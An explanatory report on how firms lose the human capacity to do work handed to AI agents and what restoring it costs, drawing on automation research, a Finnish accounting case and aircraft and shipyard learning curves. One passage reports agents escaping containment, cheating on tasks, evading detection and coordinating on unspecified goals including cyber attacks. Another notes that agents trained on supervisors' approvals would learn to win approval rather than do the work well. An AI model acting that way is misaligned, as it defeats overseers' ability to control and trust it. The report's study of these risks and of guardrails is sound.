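# Erosion of human execution capacity after organizations restructure around AI agents

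## What firms lose when AI agents take over the work, and what going back would require

After a company hands a task to AI agents, its own people may lose the ability to do it. How fast that happens and how much it costs to reverse are open questions. Firms have only recently begun giving whole jobs to AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from older cases of automation, outsourcing and interrupted production.

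Until recently, a hypothetical motor insurer employed sixty claims handlers, who read accident reports, called garages, checked policies, spotted the occasional staged collision and authorized payments. Nearly all of this is now done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work themselves, such as writing to a garage and then releasing the money. Eight handlers remain to deal with the cases the agents pass on.

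The insurer could have bought advisory AI instead, meaning a system that answers questions, explains or forecasts but leaves the action to a person. Such a system might put the chance of fraud in a given claim at 30%, but a handler would still decide whether to pay and then issue any payment. The advisory system may well be more capable than the agent, since the distinction between them is who carries out the work.

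Suppose the insurer wants to stop using agents, perhaps because of a run of wrong payments or a price rise. Whether it can depends on its execution capacity, which is its ability to have its own people settle claims at acceptable quality and volume without an agent. Volume matters as much as quality, because eight excellent handlers cannot do the work of sixty. A return is the move from work executed by agents back to work executed by people, with or without AI advice. It has two costs. The insurer would pay salaries for as long as people did the work. It would also pay a one-off restoration cost, which covers recruiting, retraining, rewriting procedures, and the late and botched claims of the first months. A firm that had kept its capacity intact would pay little beyond the salaries.

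### Four separate losses

A firm can lose execution capacity through departures, fading skills, dismantled procedures or a lack of new recruits, and any of these can happen without the others.

The simplest loss is the departure of staff. If the insurer dismisses fifty-two of its sixty claims handlers, the remaining eight are at first as good as they were before, and the manuals and software are still there, but the staff can handle fewer claims. If the fifty-two now work for competitors nearby, the insurer may be able to rehire some of them.

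Skill erosion occurs when people lose the ability to do a task, or never develop it, because a machine does it for them. It can happen even if a firm makes no one redundant. Suppose all sixty handlers stay and spend their days approving settlements that the agents propose. The claims department is still fully staffed, but after two years some of the handlers may be slow or make mistakes when they work through a raw accident file on their own.

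An insurer can also lose its process knowledge even if it keeps every skilled claims handler. Process knowledge is what an organization knows about how it does its work: routines, exceptions, records, tools and who knows what. The insurer might cancel the licence for the old case-handling screens, let its list of trusted assessors go out of date and redesign the claim form to suit the agents. Some of what it loses is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people acquire by doing and have not written down, such as the fact that one garage's estimates always run a third too high. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, a paper on what AI systems leave behind after an organization withdraws them, distinguishes the two kinds of damage. "Procedural debris" is the AI-shaped workflow that remains after the system is gone. "Capability debris" is the loss of human judgement and expertise, which can persist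 even after the old workflow is restored.

The slowest loss comes from no longer training beginners, and it doesn't reduce today's capacity. The insurer keeps its experienced handlers on difficult claims, in full practice and with all their tools, but stops taking on trainees because agents now handle the cracked windscreens and car-park scrapes on which trainees used to learn. The problem appears only when the experienced handlers retire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for dividing work between people and agents, describes this as a threat to the "apprenticeship pipeline", because the tasks that train beginners are also the most likely to go to agents first. This loss might show up early in the hiring of junior programmers.

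These losses will often occur together and make each other worse. When a firm makes staff redundant, it also loses their tacit knowledge, and without senior staff it has nobody to retrain the rest. It still helps to distinguish the losses because they have different remedies. A firm can hire to replace missing staff as long as the labour market has people who know the work, but if the whole industry stopped training handlers ten years ago, it won't find one with ten years' experience at any salary.

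### Why the question bears on AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want alternatives to agents for reasons unrelated to price or error rates. In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio recounts incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyber attacks.

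The best-known alternative, which predates those incidents, is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would be almost purely advisory, explaining and predicting but not acting. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions using those theories. Both would track their own uncertainty. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains the design by splitting agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferences about how things turn out) and intelligence. The aim is a great deal of intelligence with very little of the other two. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the central component receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January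 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

How many capable people such a system needs depends on what it is used for. One use is to replace agents. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues sketch, the system weighs competing theories and proposes the experiments most likely to tell them apart, then people run or simulate those experiments and feed the results back. That works in a laboratory because it employs people who can run experiments. At the insurer, the same system would estimate each claim, but somebody would still have to ring the garage and pay. The insurer would need its sixty handlers again, or fewer if the advice saved them enough time.

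The Scientist AI's other use is as a guardrail on agents that keep working. It estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would break some plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability passes a threshold. If, for example, the insurer's agents settled 1,200 claims a day, each with one action, and the guardrail blocked 2% of those actions, people would need to settle 24 claims a day. At a hypothetical 20 claims per handler, that would take slightly more than one handler's time, compared with 60 handlers if people took back all the claims. Any guardrail that lets most actions through will give a similar ratio. People might have even fewer claims to settle, since Bengio and colleagues suggest that a blocked action might go to a simpler, more tightly bounded AI.

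An insurer that distrusts one agent can also buy another instead of returning the work to people, but doing so rebuilds no human capacity. It has to return the work only if it objects to agents in general or to every agent on the market.

For now, the Scientist AI is intended for use as a guardrail. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organization published a formal safety case in July 2026, a mathematical argument that under stated conditions the training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agentic systems built on top of the predictor, and LawZero is itself researching such agentic extensions. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the work (LawZero, 2026).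 According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, the first working products will arrive in 2027 and will initially monitor other companies' AI systems. None of this yet requires a firm to put people back on work that agents have taken over. The research use would require that if it spread from laboratories to offices that had already let their staff go.

### What automation leaves to people

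The 24 claims a day that reach a person will tend to be the awkward ones. Factories and cockpits have long had this problem, and the classic account of it is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate human operators still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In a process plant, those tasks were usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

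Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills, which deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Yet operators have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

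Monitoring the computer is no easier, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. A firm a year into its use of agents is in the same position, so early success at stepping in is little evidence that staff could still do so in year ten. Bainbridge also wrote that operators who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and get no practice in thinking. By that reasoning, returning to work with advisory AI would restore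 some of the lost skill, but less than returning to unaided work.

The suggested remedies were a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The first is an early form of retained practice, which is work that a firm deliberately leaves to people so that they stay able to do it. Operators of the most reliable systems, who almost never have to step in, might need the most training. At one plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual.

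Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of operators and did not measure how quickly anyone's skill declined. Part of the argument also depends on time pressure. A pilot or a reactor operator has seconds or minutes to act, while a motor claim can wait until tomorrow, and Bainbridge grants that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The part that applies to office work is the point that knowledge fades, or never forms, without use.

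### The 2026 papers on agents

Six papers from 2026 extend this line of thought to present-day AI. Five are conceptual: they reason from earlier research and measure nothing new.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) comes closest to a direct update of the 1983 analysis of control rooms. It examines people who use an agent and must also supervise it. The agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission, until the user approves without looking. Users who engage less also get less practice, so their ability to catch errors fades. The paper adds a problem that control rooms in 1983 did not have. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, which would teach agents to produce whatever tired supervisors are most likely to approve.

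They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns something for the user to judge, they reply, whereas an agent prompts the user to authorize a chain of actions already under way. That difference is real, but the evidence they add is users' own reports of flagging attention and a brain-recording study of people writing essays with a chatbot. Neither tracks a workforce through a year or two of using agents, so whether people adapt remains open.

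Only Frimpong considers what happens after an organization removes a system. Frimpong argues that human capability does not come back by itself, though organizations tend to assume it will, and cites a 2018 study of an accounting firm that had switched off its automation. Frimpong's own example, a recruiting tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 and then dropped, adds no evidence of lost skill because, as Frimpong concedes, there is no verified account of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement.

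*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) focuses more on why managers would let this happen. It describes a sequence of "masking" and "erosion". Good-looking AI output persuades managers that they have replaced a capability, so they hire less and run leaner teams, and fewer people who understand the work remain while the figures still look healthy. Part of the argument relies on the weaknesses of coding tools in 2025, and better tools weaken that part. But masking does not depend on poor tools, because better output gives managers less reason to ask who on staff could produce it by hand.

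*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists "capability erosion" as one cluster in a taxonomy of risks and mostly restates earlier work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is more practical. It proposes software that routes some tasks to junior staff to train them. Agents would supply templates at first and withdraw them as the juniors improve.

The sixth paper, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), reports data but does not measure anyone's skill. The researchers had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios of what might go wrong if agents took on or helped with 2,078 real job tasks. Forty-five workers rated 450 of the scenarios for plausibility, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5. Capability erosion made up 21.3% of the scenarios, second only to agents' mistaken actions at 30.6%, and it appeared more often where an agent assisted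 a worker than where it replaced one. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that assistance is not inherently safe, which fits Bainbridge's doubts about advice. Some of that pattern may follow from the set-up, because when an agent replaces a worker, the firm loses the worker and there is no one left in the job whose skill could fade. The percentages are shares of imagined scenarios, so they don't show how often or how fast skill loss happens.

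### When a lost skill does no harm

Usually nobody has wanted a displaced skill back, although the discussion so far assumes that somebody will. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a magazine article in Communications of the ACM that mostly raises concerns about AI, opens with archers and swordsmen displaced by gunpowder, scribes by the printing press, and secretaries by the personal computer, but acknowledges that each change brought progress for society. These changes hurt the people displaced, but they did not leave society short of scribes. A printer whose press broke could repair it or buy another, so keeping copyists in practice for four centuries as a backup would have wasted money and the copyists' working lives.

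An insurer should let its claims-handling skills lapse if people no longer need them, as happened with copying. The comparison holds when the agent handles hard cases as well as easy ones, people can judge its output without the skill it replaced, and another agent can take over if it fails. Claims for cracked windscreens probably meet these conditions already, but claims involving staged collisions may not. The operators' work in Bainbridge's process plants did not, because the plants still needed operators when the automatic controls failed. As agents improve, more kinds of work will meet the conditions. A firm that can switch to another supplier's agent also risks less by losing its claims handlers than a plant with a single control system risks by losing its operators.

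The objection is weakest when all the available agents share a fault, which is the case that worries safety researchers, because replacing a failed agent with another of the same kind would not help. Mitchell and colleagues address a related objection, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated and that regulations require oversight now. This is only a partial answer, because the insurer could meet a legal duty to supervise its agents and still be unable to settle 1,200 claims a day without them.

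A middle position is to protect a few skills and let the rest go. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University quoted in Communications of the ACM, would keep some core literacy in important areas. The article's examples of "non-negotiable" skills are checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. Those skills would help a handler notice a bad settlement but would not be enough to run a claims department. A firm has to guess which specific skills to keep, one kind of work at a time, and Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University warns in the same article that the damage from deskilling will show only in hindsight. A wrong guess does the insurer far more harm if its handlers need years to relearn the work than if they need a few weeks.

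## An accounting firm that switched off its automation

One accounting firm has already had to take work back from software, and its staff were still relearning the job about two years later. Frimpong cites the firm as a warning. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened soon after the change, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds more interviews and a theory of the cause.

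The firm, called AccComp in the papers, is a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does the accounts of other businesses, including energy companies that own a lot of equipment. For years the unit used specialist software for one part of this work, but in 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that could not do that part. Neither paper reports any layoffs. The accountants responsible for the task still worked there, but they could no longer do it properly by hand.

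### The task

A fixed asset is something a business uses for years, such as a lorry or a turbine. The business spreads the cost over those years, and each year's share is called depreciation. Accounting for fixed assets is difficult in Finland because a company can record different amounts of depreciation in its accounts and on its tax return.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €20,000 a year in its accounts but deducts only €15,000 a year for tax. The remaining €5,000 is "shelf depreciation", which waits, as if on a shelf, until the company deducts it in a later year. These are invented figures, but they show how the difference builds up and then disappears:

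| End of year | Written off in the accounts so far | Deducted for tax so far | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20,000 | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| 2 | €40,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| 5 | €100,000 | €75,000 | €25,000 |
| 6 | €100,000 | €90,000 | €10,000 |
| 7 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |

Somebody has to record the difference against the right machine every year. If nobody records it for two years, the client has an unexplained gap of €10,000 for this machine, and a client with 300 such machines has €3 million to trace. Real cases are messier, because clients buy assets at different times and the rules change often. The law and the tax office give little practical advice on filling in the forms, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work. Accountants are also legally responsible for their work, and a serious mistake can lead to extra tax for the client and, in extreme cases, prison for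 the accountant.

### Years of reliable software

Until 2008, the unit's accountants did much of this by hand, using a customized module that did not fit the national rules. The new software needed only the price of each asset and a depreciation method. It calculated the depreciation for both purposes, tracked the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions that the tax agency was likely to ask.

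Rinta-Kahila points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the software was ordinary rule-based software with no machine learning. The accountants still sent the reports, so it acted less independently than an AI agent would. But it did nearly all the work before that step, and the accountants stopped checking the result.

The two papers differ on how long the firm used the software. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote that it had been in use for over a decade, with a timeline starting in 2005. In 2023 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues dated its introduction to 2008 and gave seven years of use. They don't explain the change, but seven years is more likely to be right. The later paper draws on more interviews and describes what the firm did before 2008. It also describes the team leader who managed the changeover, given the name John, as new to the firm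 at the time. John had been there for nine years, apparently counting from the first interviews in late 2016, so he arrived in about 2007 or 2008 and could not have run a changeover in 2005.

### What broke

The software was working properly, but managers dropped it because they wanted the whole company on one accounting system. In Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila explains that the firm expected its fixed-asset accountants to manage without the software because fixed assets were their job.

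Before the switch, the accountants told managers which features they wanted in the new system, but they could not give a full list because they did not know everything the old one did. The planners left out one "luxury feature" that turned out to allocate depreciation differences to individual assets. The accountants didn't do the allocation by hand either, because they did not know that anyone had to. According to the 2018 paper, the differences went unallocated for two years. Accounts of when anyone noticed range from some months to about a year after the switch.

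Clients and the tax agency were the first to complain. They asked why figures in the balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers. The head of the unit, whom the researchers call Carol, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and the accountant could say only that they came from the old software's report. The firm had to hire consultants from the vendor whose product it had just dropped. The consultants traced the differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

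Managers could hardly have foreseen this from their usual figures. While the software was running, errors fell, the tax agency asked fewer questions and auditors had no complaints. Those results measured the accountants and the software together, not what the accountants could do alone. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, that the system was in a way "too perfect". Even switching it off did not expose the problem at once. A forgotten calculation creates a gap that grows without any error message until somebody compares the two sets of figures. A trial of a few days without the software would probably have missed it.

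The researchers treat all this as skill erosion, but the most damaging mistake looks at least as much like a loss of process knowledge. The accountants didn't try to allocate the differences because nobody had told them that the step existed. A written list of everything the old software did, checked against the new system before the switch, might have prevented that mistake even if no accountant had practised the calculation for seven years. The list would not have helped them carry out the step, which was a separate difficulty once they knew about it.

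### The expert who left

As a precaution, the firm had appointed one accountant as the software's "key user", who attended outside courses on the fixed-asset rules and passed on the contents in internal training sessions. Managers encouraged other accountants to attend the outside courses but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew.

The key user disliked the decision to remove the software and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost its designated expert almost exactly when it first needed one. The two losses may have been connected, because a person who has built a role around a system has a reason to leave when the system is removed. A firm that relies on such a person is therefore more likely to lose both together than the ordinary rate of resignations would suggest.

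Even before that, the arrangement had done little to spread knowledge. One of the two specialist fixed-asset accountants, called Amy in the later paper, recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software would handle any change in the law. Others at the firm besides the key user had understood the work. Carol knew it very well, John had a good grasp of it, and the other specialist, Sue, had long experience of fixed assets. The firm still had to pay the vendor for help correcting its clients' accounts, so a few knowledgeable people, two of them busy managing, were not enough.

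### How the loss fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss through feedback loops. They adapted a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix for a symptom makes people neglect the slower cure. For instance, someone who treats tiredness with coffee may never start sleeping more.

At the accounting firm, the symptom was a tedious, complicated task. An accountant could reduce the burden by working carefully on each report, which builds skill and makes the next one easier. The researchers call this the mindfulness loop, which is slow because learning takes time. In the reliance loop, the accountant gives the task to the software and the burden drops immediately. Neither loop is necessarily harmful, and an accountant can use both at once.

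The harm starts with complacency. As the software kept getting things right, the accountants saw no reason to worry and paid less attention. The researchers divide attention into awareness of the steps, keeping up with the law and checking the finished report, and the interviewees described neglecting all three. They rarely opened the help function that explained the software's calculations, and they lost interest in training. Mary, an accountant with some fixed-asset duties, copied the software's suggested replies to the tax agency without thinking much about them. Accountants who pay less attention forget the work or never learn it, so doing it by hand becomes harder. This makes the software even more attractive, which repeats the cycle.

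Another loop involves management. Accountants who spend less time on fixed assets get more of their other work done, so the unit performs better. Managers see good results and no harm, so they have no business case for making people attend training. When managers stop insisting, the accountants give the task even less attention, and their skills decline further. The researchers suggest that outside pressure can interrupt this loop in some professions. Hospitals, for example, answer to a public that expects their staff to stay competent. The accounting firm had professional standards too, but nobody enforced them as long as the reports were correct.

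According to the researchers, some of the software's best features made the problem worse. It rarely failed and could handle difficult cases. Its explanations reassured even people who never read them, because they knew they could look things up if they needed to.

*Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, gives a slightly different account. It separates carrying out a task from controlling it, which means understanding the steps and being able to tell whether the result is right. The firm meant the software only to carry out tasks, while its accountants kept control. But the software also interpreted the rules, followed changes in the law and checked its own reports, so the accountants gradually gave up control as well. Many firms now plan to have staff supervise AI agents in much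 the same way, and Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors apply to those plans too.

For an individual accountant, the loops perhaps add little to the simpler explanation that people forget what they don't do. The management loop is more useful, because forgetting alone does not explain why the firm let the training lapse after it had noticed the risk and appointed someone to deal with it. The model is a diagram of arrows without numbers, so it can't be used to predict whether a skill will last two years or ten, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say precisely when the loss happened. In 2022 and 2023 they showed the model to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. Their approval makes the model plausible, but it does not test whether the loops operate as drawn.

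### Relearning the work

The accountants could still open past client accounts in an offline version of the old software, so they began by copying its finished tax reports into Excel to work out how it had calculated each figure. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the software's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and worked through problems together. As they went, they wrote new manuals for themselves and future recruits.

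Managers ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on chamber of commerce courses, which were now compulsory. The firm kept buying help from the vendor for the hardest cases. Carol also wanted the whole team to have the knowledge, so that a team leader would step in only when nobody else could find the answer.

Neither paper gives a date by which the accountants had recovered. In November 2016, three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling. By mid-2017, one and a half to two and a half years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. A firm that knew what was missing and gave people time to study it might recover much faster. At this firm, nobody knew for the first months that there was anything to relearn, and afterwards the accountants studied while serving their clients.

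The researchers returned in 2020 to check their explanation of the case, interviewing John twice and Sue, Amy and Mary once each. They asked whether the loss had been inevitable and what might have prevented it, but they did not test anyone's ability to do the work. Mary said the process had become clearer as the team's skills improved, so accountants no longer had to keep consulting the instructions. She probably said this in 2020, since her only earlier interview took place while the team was still in difficulty. Her remark suggests that the recovery lasted, but it can't show whether the accountants were as good as those who did the work before 2008.

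The cost of the return is also unclear. The firm had to restore manual work with consultants, courses, workshops and new manuals, and staff spent hours correcting old accounts, but neither paper gives a figure for any of this. The extra labour was a separate, continuing expense. Before the firm switched off its automation, Sue had mainly done general accounting, with some fixed-asset work. Afterwards, fixed-asset work took up most of her time, and she disliked the change. John still favoured automation. He complained that margins in outsourced accounting were thin and that manual work on fixed assets took far too long.

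Yet John also called what had happened "a good return to the roots", because accountants who understood the calculations would notice if software got one wrong. He was deeply frustrated that the firm had removed the old system without an equivalent replacement, and he later still considered that system highly beneficial. He thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The firm seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Asatiani and colleagues report that the firm added automation to the new system once the accountants had relearned the basics, but only for repetitive work, so that people kept control of the task.

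### How far to trust the case

The researchers found this case by chance, when several accountants they were asking about automation in general mentioned the trouble with fixed assets. They are therefore less likely to have talked the firm into a problem it did not have, and in later interviews they avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee raised it. But the case can't show how common such trouble is, because the researchers would have had no reason to investigate a firm that dropped similar software without difficulty. The 2018 paper also cites research pointing the other way, including a study by Sayed in which accounting and planning software did not deskill the employees who used it.

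The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at the firm, two at the vendor and one at an association of accounting firms. Only three of the people interviewed for the first paper had used both the old system and the new one, and according to the later paper, four had experienced skill erosion themselves. Their stories agree, but they are recollections by colleagues who had been through the same bad year or two. No one measured the accountants' skills in 2008, in 2015 or afterwards. The job may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to skill, since the law had changed in the meantime and the new system offered less help than the old one.

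At least one accountant, Amy, had not done fixed-asset accounting before the software arrived, so she had few manual skills to lose. Her case is closer to a failure to learn than to erosion. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of failure directly, which the case did not, in an experiment reported in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*. They asked 291 people to make investment decisions in 12 simulated markets. Participants could improve by working out which of four "experts" to believe. About half of them also received forecasts from a machine-learning model for the first six markets, then lost them without warning.

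While they had the forecasts, these participants chose the better investment 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those without them. In the last six markets, when nobody had forecasts, they chose correctly 61.9% of the time and the others 65.1%. Their score was close to what the unaided group had achieved as beginners, which suggests that they had learned little while they had help. The participants made every decision themselves, so even AI that only gives advice can keep people from learning a task. But the loss was small, and over the whole experiment the people who had received forecasts still did better, by 66.8% to 62.7%. The experiment took about half an hour and tested beginners, so it doesn't show how quickly an experienced accountant like Sue forgets.

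A firm that has restructured around AI agents would differ from this one in ways that could make a return to manual work harder or easier. The accounting firm still employed its accountants, whereas a firm that had dismissed them would have to find people before it could train them. The old software followed fixed rules, so the accountants could work backwards from a finished report to the calculation behind it, but an AI agent's results may be much harder to reconstruct. The vendor employed people who understood Finnish tax law well enough to write it into software, while a company that sells general-purpose agents might have no such specialists to send.

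On the other hand, relearning might be considerably faster today. The accountants of 2016 had to learn from old spreadsheets, manuals and occasional courses. Accountants now could ask an advisory AI to explain shelf depreciation, work through a client's accounts with them and point out a missing step. However, the results from Bauer and colleagues suggest that people would learn less if they simply accepted the AI's answers.

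## Wartime shipyards and the Lockheed L-1011: how fast organizations forget

Nobody at the Finnish accounting firm measured how much skill it lost each year, but shipyards and aircraft factories logged the hours that went into each ship or plane. Economists have used those logs to estimate organizational forgetting, the decline in an organization's productivity or quality as it loses knowledge gained from past work. For one group of wartime shipyards, the estimates range from no loss to a loss of a quarter of all knowledge every month.

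### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936, T. P. Wright reported that the inputs needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If the first plane takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. Economists write this learning curve as

L = A·K^(−b)

L is the labour hours needed for one more unit, which could be a ship, a plane or a settled insurance claim. K is accumulated knowledge, measured in units of past output. A is the hours a unit takes when K equals 1, and b sets how steeply the hours fall as K grows. On Wright's 20% curve, b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

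In the original version, K is everything the organization has ever produced, so it can only rise. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, credits Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) with introducing the idea that it can also fall. Their version adds a second equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here t is the month, q(t) is that month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of last month's knowledge that survives, so the depreciation rate is 1−λ. If λ is 0.95, a yard with a K of 100 that builds ten ships ends the month with 105, and one that builds nothing ends it with 95. If a yard keeps building ten ships a month, its K levels off at q/(1−λ), or 200, where monthly losses equal gains. With a monthly loss of 25%, it would level off at 40.

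When production stops, q is zero and K shrinks by the same percentage every month. Its half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(λ), or about 13.5 months at a 5% monthly loss and 2.4 months at 25%.

Researchers cannot observe K or λ directly, so they use records of hours and output to find the λ that makes the formula fit best. If hours depend more on recent output than on the total ever produced, the best-fitting λ is below 1. Late deliveries or a more complicated product can also raise hours after a slow period, and researchers who leave these factors out of the formula will mistake their effects for forgetting. Both big disputes in this field are about such omissions.

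### The Liberty ships

The US Maritime Commission launched the Liberty programme in 1941 to expand the merchant fleet. According to Bongers, the programme produced 2,708 ships, of which 2,580 were of a single standard type built by 16 yards. Because so many ships shared one design, the programme became the most popular case in research on learning curves. The labour needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944.

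Argote, Beckman and Epple fitted the formula with forgetting to records from 13 yards. Bongers reports that, by their estimate, only 3.2% of the knowledge a yard had at the start of a year would remain at the end. That is a loss of about 25% a month, so a yard would have been working almost entirely from what it had learned in the past few months.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting, and possibly none. The records allowed Thompson to control for changes in what the yards built. About one ship in twenty was not of the standard type, and a yard that switched to a more complicated ship would need more hours even if it had forgotten nothing. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve, since the estimate of λ depends on the shape assumed for the rest of the formula.

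The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* gives a more definite figure for Thompson's estimate, 3–6% a month, which it takes from a writer named Hidalgo. Hidalgo adds that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only at the top of the range. At 3% a month, it would take almost two years. These second-hand figures also omit Thompson's own conclusion that the rate may be zero.

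The estimates of learning in these yards had similar problems. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) showed that the estimates changed once the calculation included the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the apparent progress also came from building worse ships. Better cranes and lower welding standards both reduce the hours needed per ship, regardless of what the workers have learned.

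Staff turnover is an obvious possible cause of any forgetting, and Thompson used the archival data to examine the link. Shipbuilding had relatively high turnover. If the yards forgot almost nothing despite it, much of their knowledge must have been outside individual welders' heads, perhaps in the layout of the yard, the tools and the foremen. If they forgot as fast as Argote and colleagues estimated, turnover could explain part of the loss, but the formula alone cannot show how much. It contains only hours and output, so it gives the same λ whether workers left or stayed and grew rusty.

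### The airliner that became harder to build

Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, points out that a 20% learning curve with no forgetting and a 25% curve with 5% forgetting might fit the records of a smooth military programme equally well. The same problem probably affects the Liberty yards, which had orders throughout the war. Thompson's low estimate of forgetting is therefore better evidence about yards that kept building than about a yard that closed.

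Benkard studied a much less regular programme, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that sold badly. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at a rate that varied from 4 to 42 a year. The hours per plane fell as expected until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again, although Lockheed was gaining experience with every plane.

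An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but doesn't fit the whole production run. When Benkard let knowledge depreciate in the model, the unexplained variation fell by more than three quarters. In the fullest version of Benkard's model, Lockheed kept about 96% of its knowledge from one month to the next and 61% over a year, a half-life of 17 months. This version also accounts for the L-1011-500, a shorter variant that Lockheed began building in 1978. Experience on the older variants counted for only about 70% as much on the new one, so the first L-1011-500 took about 25% more labour than another plane of the old type would have.

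Benkard's estimate of a 39% annual loss of know-how covers the whole organization, not individual mechanics, and a large part of the loss probably came from layoffs. An aircraft maker that lays workers off often cannot rehire them later, so it has to train new ones. The industry's union contract spread the disruption further by letting senior workers who lost their posts "bump" junior colleagues out of theirs, and those colleagues could then bump others. Promotions set off similar chains, and a single opening could change as many as ten jobs. Few offices have a rule like that, so an office with the same number of departures might lose know-how more slowly than Lockheed did.

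The timing fits this explanation. Hours per plane peaked around the 181st plane, in March 1980, when output had recovered and many workers would have been new to their jobs. If the cause had been idle workers kept on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane would have peaked when output was lowest.

However, the new model, the L-1011-500, arrived during the same period. Benkard also tested a simpler explanation, in which every plane built after its introduction took a fixed percentage more labour. This left about 7% of the variation unexplained, almost exactly as much as the version with forgetting. Benkard preferred the forgetting explanation because the L-1011-500 became steadily harder to build for about two years, which a fixed penalty cannot explain, so the case for forgetting at Lockheed depends heavily on those two years.

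### Strikes and missing parts

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that researchers have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations fit the evidence at least as well. In the 1980s, Nickelsburg and Pilarski were economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, where they analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner.

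They suspected more mundane problems. A factory that speeds up after a slump may run short of parts, so workers wait or do jobs out of order. Airlines with grounded planes may demand parts from unfinished ones. In *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Clement (2011) reports that a model with these factors and strikes followed the MD-80's actual costs very closely. The model also accounted for a rise in costs while the factory was increasing output, which is when a theory of forgetting would predict trouble.

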